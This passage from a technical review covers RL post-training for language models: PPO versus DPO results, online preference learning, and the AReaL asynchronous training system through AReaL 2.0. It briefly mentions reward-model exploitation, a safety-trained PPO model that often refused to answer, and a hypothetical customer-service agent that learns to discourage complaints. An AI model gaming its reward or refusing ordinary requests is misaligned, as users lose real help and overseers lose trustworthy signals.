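The most useful part of the study may be its explanation of PPO's bad reputation. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B on APPS, a set of programming problems, and rewarded programs that passed all the tests. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of five programs worked. After SFT alone, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems. Ordinary PPO, with batches of 64 answers, lowered this to 18.0%.

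They then added three changes cumulatively. *Advantage normalization* rescales the advantages to a standard average and spread, so that a few extreme values can't dominate an update. It raised the score to 38.1%, about the same as after SFT. Larger batches, 512 answers by default, raised it to 42.3%, in line with the group's earlier advice for MAPPO. Finally, slowly updating the reference model as a moving average of the policy's weights raised it to 44.4%. Because the changes were added in a fixed order, the figures don't show how much each would help alone.

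On HH-RLHF, the same three changes raised the reward score only from 0.706 to 0.718. Untuned PPO would have seemed acceptable to a researcher who tried it on dialogue but harmful to one who tried it on code.

The moving reference calls for some caution because it lets the policy drift any distance from the SFT model, provided it drifts slowly. This is fairly safe on programming problems, where tests are hard to pass with incorrect code. With a learned reward model, it weakens the main protection against exploiting the reward model's errors.

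The main result came from CodeContest, a harder set of competition problems. Each model generated 1,000 programs per problem, checked them on the public tests and submitted ten. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, SFT 15.2%, iterated DPO 3.2% and DPO none. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system with 41 billion parameters, had solved 16.4%. On the validation problems, though, AlphaCode solved 21.0% and PPO 19.7%.

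DPO's zero on this task is weaker evidence against it than it looks, because the comparison changed the training data as well as the algorithm. DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, and the resulting model wrote meaningless fragments. PPO learned from programs the model generated during training. The starting point also made a large difference to DPO. In an appendix test on APPS with a 13B model, DPO averaged 0.24% when training began from the pretrained model and 12.8% when it began after SFT, while PPO rose from 13.8% to 15.1%.

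The abstract states that PPO can surpass other alignment methods "in all cases", but the tables show exceptions. On APPS with the 7B model, SFT beat PPO at all three difficulty levels (30.0% against 29.4% on the easiest). Iterated DPO had slightly higher safety rates than PPO with both Llama 1 and Llama 2. When the group removed all pairs with two safe or two unsafe answers, PPO did worse than DPO on safety (94.9% against 95.8%) and far worse on helpfulness (−8.04 against −2.86). The reward model then had only safety to learn from and favoured refusals, and the PPO model often declined to answer.

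### Fresh data or a different loss?

Soon afterwards, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a more even comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B with both methods on the same five preference datasets and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Its average gain of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where DPO had done badly. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method. With DPO alone, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the dataset.

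Neither study separates the effect of PPO's loss from that of its fresh samples. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, did so by varying how often DPO gets new data. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Offline DPO used answers written before training began, online DPO generated new ones at every update, and "semi-online" versions used answers from a model refreshed every 5 to 100 updates. They compared these with GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no critic and instead compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

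| Training | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval, % won |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Fresh data brought a large gain, especially on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions. The choice of loss function made little difference in mathematics, but DPO's did somewhat better on general instructions. In mathematics, refreshing the data only once every 100 updates was enough, with a score of 58.9%.

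This is hard to reconcile with the failure of iterated DPO on code. One possible reason is that the groups differed in how they handled problems the model couldn't solve. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped them. On APPS, Xu and colleagues used a correct program from the dataset as the preferred answer, which reintroduces the distribution shift that iteration was meant to remove. This explanation is a guess, since the models and tasks also differ.

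### Why a reward model helps

It is odd that fresh samples improve results, because their labels usually come from a reward model trained on the original comparisons and so contain no new information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues studied this on a summarization task, using the DPO loss for both offline and online training. In the online version, the model generated 25 summaries per prompt, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. Online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO with the same starting model, human data and number of updates.

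They then tried to rule out explanations. Xu and colleagues had suggested that the offline problem is harder to optimize, but here the optimizer was identical, and nearly tripling the online training data barely helped. The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model learns the easier task from limited data, and online training then searches for a policy that produces summaries the reward model scores highly. Consistent with this, a much smaller reward model picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the size of the policy.

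*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this idea. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, while a DPO policy has to encode, at every token, how good the possible endings are likely to be, which is a more complicated function even when the reward is simple. In the paper's two-token example, an answer has $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's error shrinks like $k \log d / n$ and DPO's like $d/n$. For 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the numerators are roughly 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants. However, achieving the reward model's rate requires an impractical search for the right features, and the guarantee for a practical method improves more slowly with more data.

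Their theory also predicts that DPO should do better when the reward model is too simple to capture what people want but the policy is not, because going through the reward model loses information. Small experiments with GPT-2 Large matched this prediction. PPO-style RLHF did better with a perfect reward model and a restricted policy, and online DPO did better with a weak reward model and a full policy. Whether DPO is better than PPO therefore depends partly on the reward model, whose training Xu and colleagues left for future work.

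### Comparisons and practice in 2026

Two papers from 2026 add to the evidence for training on newly generated answers. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that, in the worst case, learners limited to the starting model's samples need far more data than on-policy DPO. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* reports that iterated DPO consistently beat the offline version, and that separate preference models judged new answers more accurately than the preferences implied by a DPO policy.

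A fixed ranking of algorithms has less support. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) covers about 240 training runs with eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their ranking changed with model size, task and scoring rule. Switching among 20 variants of the DPO loss changed results by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for changing the general type of training and 50 for changing model size. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), PPO scored 4.94 and DPO 4.70 on SmolLM-3B, while PPO scored 6.23 and DPO 6.45 on Llama 3.2 3B. These gaps mean little because neither method moved the models far from their starting scores of 4.84 and 6.33.

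DPO can also clearly outperform GRPO. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested whether models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters rely on the text they are given when it conflicts with what they learned earlier. DPO brought them close to the maximum score on questions like those in its training data, while GRPO helped only slightly. GRPO did improve the measures it was rewarded for, so its small gain on these questions may be due more to a poorly chosen reward than to a weak algorithm.

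Developers have stopped treating DPO and PPO as alternatives. Lambert and Timbers (2026) report in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that open recipes in 2024 typically ran SFT, then DPO, then RL with rewards that a program can check, while closed labs used many stages of RLHF. In 2025 the success of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model made large-scale RL central to post-training. The newest recipes train many specialist models and merge them into one through on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from how the specialists would have continued them.

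## 2025 to 2026: AReaL, a system for training reasoning models and agents

Fresh answers improve training, but a reasoning model takes a long time to write them because it writes out its reasoning first and can use tens of thousands of tokens. A *synchronous* training system generates a whole batch of answers before it updates the weights and starts the next batch, so every GPU has to wait for the longest answer. If most answers take three minutes and one takes fifteen, most of the hardware sits idle for twelve minutes each round. Fu and colleagues note that extra GPUs help little, because each one then handles fewer answers at a time and spends its time reading from memory rather than calculating.

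Some earlier systems saved time by generating one batch of answers while training on the previous one. They still had to wait for the longest answer in each batch, because all the answers in a batch had to come from the same version of the model. AReaL, the open-source system that Wu's group built with Ant Group, dropped that requirement in June 2025.

The group had experience with such systems. Wei Fu, AReaL's lead author, was Wu's doctoral student. His *CV* describes SRL, which ran games on more than 10,000 processor cores and was the first system to reproduce OpenAI's hide-and-seek results. AReaL's direct predecessor was ReaLHF, also called ReaL, a system for RLHF. Generation and training run best with different arrangements of the model across GPUs, so ReaLHF rearranged the weights between stages. It was at least twice as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat but still synchronous.

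### Generating and training at the same time

AReaL gives three quarters of the GPUs to generation and the rest to training, and both run continuously. It has four components:

- Rollout workers write the answers.
- A reward service checks them, for example by running a program against its tests.
- Trainer workers collect finished answers from a buffer and update the weights whenever they have a full batch. They use each answer only once.
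- A rollout controller sends out prompts, passes answers to the reward service and then to the buffer, and tells the rollout workers when new weights are ready.

New weights often arrive while the rollout workers are in the middle of an answer. The workers then stop, load the new weights, use them to redo the stored intermediate calculations for the text so far, and continue from the same token. The first 5,000 tokens of an answer might come from version 10 of the model and the next 3,000 from version 11. Interrupting answers raised generation speed by 12% for a 1.5B model and 17% for a 7B model, compared with letting each answer finish first.

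PPO assumes that a single policy produced the whole answer. Fu and colleagues prove that a mixed answer still fits this assumption. The state includes all the text so far, so no state can occur both before and after the switch. One can therefore define a single policy that matches version 10 on the earlier states and version 11 on the later ones. Training doesn't need this policy to be built, because it uses only the probability each token had when a worker generated it. The proof shows that the correction for old data is well defined, but not that mixed answers are as useful for training as answers from a single version.

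### Limiting staleness

If generation ran ahead freely, the trainer would end up with very old answers. The controller therefore starts a new answer only if

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_r - 1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta$$

where $N_r$ is the number of answers started so far, including the new one, $B$ is the batch size, $i$ is the current version of the model and $\eta$ is the staleness limit. The brackets mean rounding down.

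With a batch size of 100, version 10 and a limit of 4, the left side can be at most 14, so the system can have started at most 1,500 answers. Training has already used 1,000 of them, which leaves up to 500 in progress or in the buffer. Answer 1,500 belongs to the fifteenth batch, which will update version 14. If the system started that answer under version 10, the answer will be four versions old when training uses it, which is the limit. This works only if training uses answers roughly in the order the system started them, so the trainer takes the oldest first. A limit of 0 makes the system synchronous again, and a very small limit lets a few long answers hold up generation.

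### Decoupled PPO

Standard PPO uses the policy that produced the data both to correct for the data's age and as the baseline from which clipping measures the policy's change. The second use causes problems when the data is old.

Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10, a recent policy gives it 0.20, and the policy now in training gives it 0.22. The advantage is positive and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Standard PPO computes a ratio of 2.2, above the limit of 1.2, so the token contributes nothing to the gradient. If the advantage were negative, clipping would not apply and training would lower the token's probability. Stale data can therefore lower the probability of tokens that have already become much more likely, but can't raise it further. The reverse holds for tokens that have become much less likely. Overall, this pulls the model back towards the old policy.

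Decoupled PPO, which Hilton and colleagues introduced in 2022 and tested on Atari games, uses a different policy for each purpose. The behaviour policy $\pi_{\text{behav}}$ is the one that generated the token, and the proximal policy $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is a recent one:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}} \min\Big(u_t^{\text{prox}}\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}\big(u_t^{\text{prox}},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon\big)\hat{A}_t\Big)\right], \qquad u_t^{\text{prox}} = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

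For the same token, $u_t^{\text{prox}}$ is 0.22/0.20 = 1.1. This is within the limit, so the model still learns from the token. Clipping begins only when the token's probability rises above 0.24. The factor in front is 0.20/0.10 = 2, because the proximal policy is twice as likely to produce this token as the old policy was. AReaL uses the weights from just before each training step as the proximal policy, which requires an extra pass through the model to recompute every token's probability.

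Fu and colleagues also simplified AReaL's PPO by switching off the critic and the reference model. A correct answer earns a reward of 5 and a wrong one −5, and the program normalizes these rewards across a batch of 512 prompts with 16 answers each. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Training does not penalize the model for moving away from the SFT model. The group had already loosened this penalty in 2024 by letting the reference model change.

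### Accuracy and speed

To test the objective, Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on mathematics with different staleness limits. AIME24 is a hard 2024 competition, and MATH 500 is an easier set of problems. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Staleness limit | AIME24, standard | AIME24, decoupled | MATH 500, standard | MATH 500, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | – | 89.2 | – |
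| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| None | 34.0 | 36.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

The largest gap, 23.3 against 42.2 at a limit of 4, is probably not typical. The standard version did worse there than with much older data, and worse than the model before any training (29.3), so that run may have gone wrong. The gap of about 5 points at a limit of 8 is a better guide. Even with decoupling, AIME24 scores fall once the limit reaches 16.

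AReaL's headline result is a 2.77-fold speedup over its own synchronous mode on the smallest model. Its speedup over verl, a widely used synchronous system, is smaller.

| Model | verl, hours | AReaL synchronous, hours | AReaL, hours | Speedup over verl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | 33.6 | 41.0 | 14.8 | 2.3 |
| 7B, mathematics | 52.1 | 57.7 | 25.4 | 2.1 |
| 14B, coding | 44.4 | 48.8 | 21.9 | 2.0 |
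| 32B, coding | 46.4 | 51.1 | 31.1 | 1.5 |

Halving the training time is still a large saving, and the main accuracy scores barely changed (63.0 synchronous and 63.1 asynchronous for the 7B model on AIME24). On AIME25, the following year's competition, the 7B model's score dropped from 50.0 to 47.3. Fu and colleagues ran each experiment once, with the same random seed, because repeats were too expensive, so it is unclear whether that drop or the small gains elsewhere are noise.

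A smaller experiment suggests that allowing very little staleness gives most of the speedup. On eight GPUs, with a context of 8,000 tokens, raising the staleness limit from 0 to 1 increased throughput by 76%. Raising it from 1 to 16 added only another 9%. Longer answers vary more in length, so training on them may benefit more from a high limit.

### Later tests and replacements

Some of the best independent evidence for the correction comes from a mistake in *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026), which compared a new method, SAN, with PPO, using answers from a model refreshed only every 96 updates. Pan's PPO measured change from a recent policy but omitted the factor $\pi_{\text{prox}}/\pi_{\text{behav}}$. Accuracy on school mathematics problems peaked at 73–74% and then fell below 30% in all three runs. With the factor included and capped at 2, the runs ended at 76–79%. The factor alone prevented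 the collapse, since Pan made only one update per batch, which meant the policy in training was still identical to the recent policy and clipping had no effect.

Pan mainly warns about such comparisons. SAN seemed to win until Pan found several errors in the setup, including a random seed that never reached the competing method and a queue that supplied its first batch for training 33 times. SAN's lead on verl then disappeared, but it still led by 7 to 10 points in a second training program.

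Li, Shi-Liang Wu and Shen (2026), at Huawei Canada, tried to reduce the computation the method needs. In *A-3PO*, they tested decoupled training inside AReaL and avoided the extra pass through the model by estimating the proximal policy as a point between the behaviour policy and the policy in training. The older the data, the closer the estimate is to the policy in training. For the token above, with data eight versions old, the estimate is 0.20, the same as the recomputed value. With data two versions old, it is 0.15, and PPO would clip the token.

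On Qwen3-8B, synchronous training took 26.15 hours, decoupled training 16.10 and A-3PO 14.54. A-3PO's advertised 1.8-fold speedup is therefore over synchronous training, and it was only about 1.1 times as fast as decoupled training. The two asynchronous methods scored about 0.63, against 0.44 for the synchronous one. This is suspicious because fresh data should be at least as good as stale data, so the synchronous run may have been poorly tuned. A-3PO may also be unstable. In the simulated-delay experiments in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026), it had the best average score on Qwen3-1.7B but collapsed on Qwen3-8B.

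Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) found in *Prosperity Before Collapse* that clipping mostly removes tokens about which the model is uncertain, often the most useful ones for training. Without clipping, training on stale data at first went much better and then collapsed. Their method, M2PO, computes the squared logarithm of each token's probability ratio and drops the tokens with the largest values until the average is at most 0.04. The token whose probability went from 0.10 to 0.22 has a value of 0.62, so a batch could keep about one such token in every 15 if the rest had hardly changed.

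M2PO matched training on fresh data even when the data was at least 256 updates old. AReaL counts staleness in training steps, and both groups make four updates per step, so 256 updates equal 64 steps. Decoupled PPO had begun to lose accuracy at 16 steps. Zheng and colleagues list AReaL's objective among methods that tend to become unstable with very stale data. AReaL's developers have since added M2PO to the system, along with DPO, according to the project page by Fu and colleagues. *Stale but Stable* (2026) proposes another replacement, in which the limit on each update depends on how stale the data is.

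A limit on the number of versions may also be the wrong control, or an incomplete one. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, found that the largest stable learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes. A lower rate can merely postpone the collapse, so a run can be unstable even if its scores rise for a long time. They used GRPO without correcting for staleness, and decoupled PPO may tolerate more staleness. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the staleness an answer accumulates during generation from what it accumulates while waiting in the buffer, and uses this distinction to choose which answers to discard. This improved results while keeping most of the speed.

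Despite these alternatives, researchers still use the original method. *Sherpa* (2026), a project that trains language models to teach, uses AReaL with decoupled PPO.

### From single answers to agents

Asynchronous training suits agents even better than mathematics, because the time an agent takes to search the web or run programs varies far more. In August 2025 the group released ASearcher, a search agent trained with AReaL. Wu was the last author on the paper. During training, ASearcher sometimes used tools for more than 40 turns and wrote more than 150,000 tokens in one attempt. It averaged 58.7 on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and 51.1 on xBench. Fu describes these scores as better than those of existing open-source 32B agents.

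Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. It put a relay between the agent and the training system, so developers could train an existing agent by changing a single request address, without altering the agent's own code, according to GMT8 Press' *Ant Group teams up with Tsinghua University* (2026).

Longer tasks also exposed a weakness that Fu and colleagues had acknowledged in 2025, the fixed division of GPUs between generation and training. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's system for training agents that work for hours and process nearly a million tokens per attempt. Under a fixed division, the training GPUs may wait a long time for a batch, and later the generation GPUs have little to do. QwenGyre moves GPUs between generation and training as demand changes, without interrupting agents at work. It ran 1.38 to 1.78 times as fast as an asynchronous setup with a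 fixed division, the design for which Wang and colleagues cite AReaL, and 1.21 to 1.85 times as fast as a setup in which all GPUs alternate between generation and training. The similar ranges suggest that a fixed division loses much of its advantage over alternating on very long tasks. Alibaba used QwenGyre on its flagship model, Qwen 3.8, whose score on a test of building whole software repositories rose from 52.5% to 58.5% in 48 training steps.

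### AReaL 2.0: learning from a deployed agent

AReaL 2.0, released in July 2026, trains agents on the work they do for actual users. Its report lists several of Wu's regular coauthors, including Wei Fu, Shusheng Xu and Jiaxuan Gao. Wu's role is unclear, so it is safer to attribute the report's arguments to the AReaL team than to him.

The working part of AReaL 2.0 is fairly small. An agent normally sends requests to a server that runs its language model, but with AReaL 2.0 it sends them to a *gateway*. A *router* keeps each conversation on the same path, a *data proxy* records what the agent did, and an *agent-compute worker* both runs the model and trains it on the records. Yan and colleagues connected one existing agent, Hermes, this way. They report no measurements, so there is no evidence yet that Hermes or any other agent improved.

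The rest is a proposal. Yan and colleagues want a common format for recording each step an agent takes, including feedback that arrives later. They also want a control system that chooses the right kind of update. It might add a missing fact to the agent's memory, or improve a tool's description if the agent fails to pick the right tool. It would change the model's weights only when failures persist across many customers and tasks. Before release, developers would replay past tasks with the updated agent, then try it on a small share of users, and could go back to the old version. NetEase's *Agent的自演进，被刚刚开源的AReaL 2.0按下了加速键* (2026), a report on the launch, also notes that the team has not built the full system.

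The proposal is a marked change from the 2025 paper. In answering the NeurIPS conference's checklist, Fu and colleagues wrote that a training system "has a limited social impact". That was already debatable, since cheaper training makes it easier to build capable models for any purpose, but at least their experiments used mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Customer feedback is much easier to exploit. An agent rewarded whenever a customer doesn't reopen a complaint may learn to discourage complaints rather than resolve them.

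Yan and colleagues warn that not every reward is safe to optimize, and they oppose "unreviewed hot-swapping of agent behavior". AReaL 2.0 can already update a deployed agent's weights, but the replay tests, the privacy controls between customers and the system for staging and reversing updates are still to come. Until then, anyone who trains a live agent with it has to supply their own safeguards.
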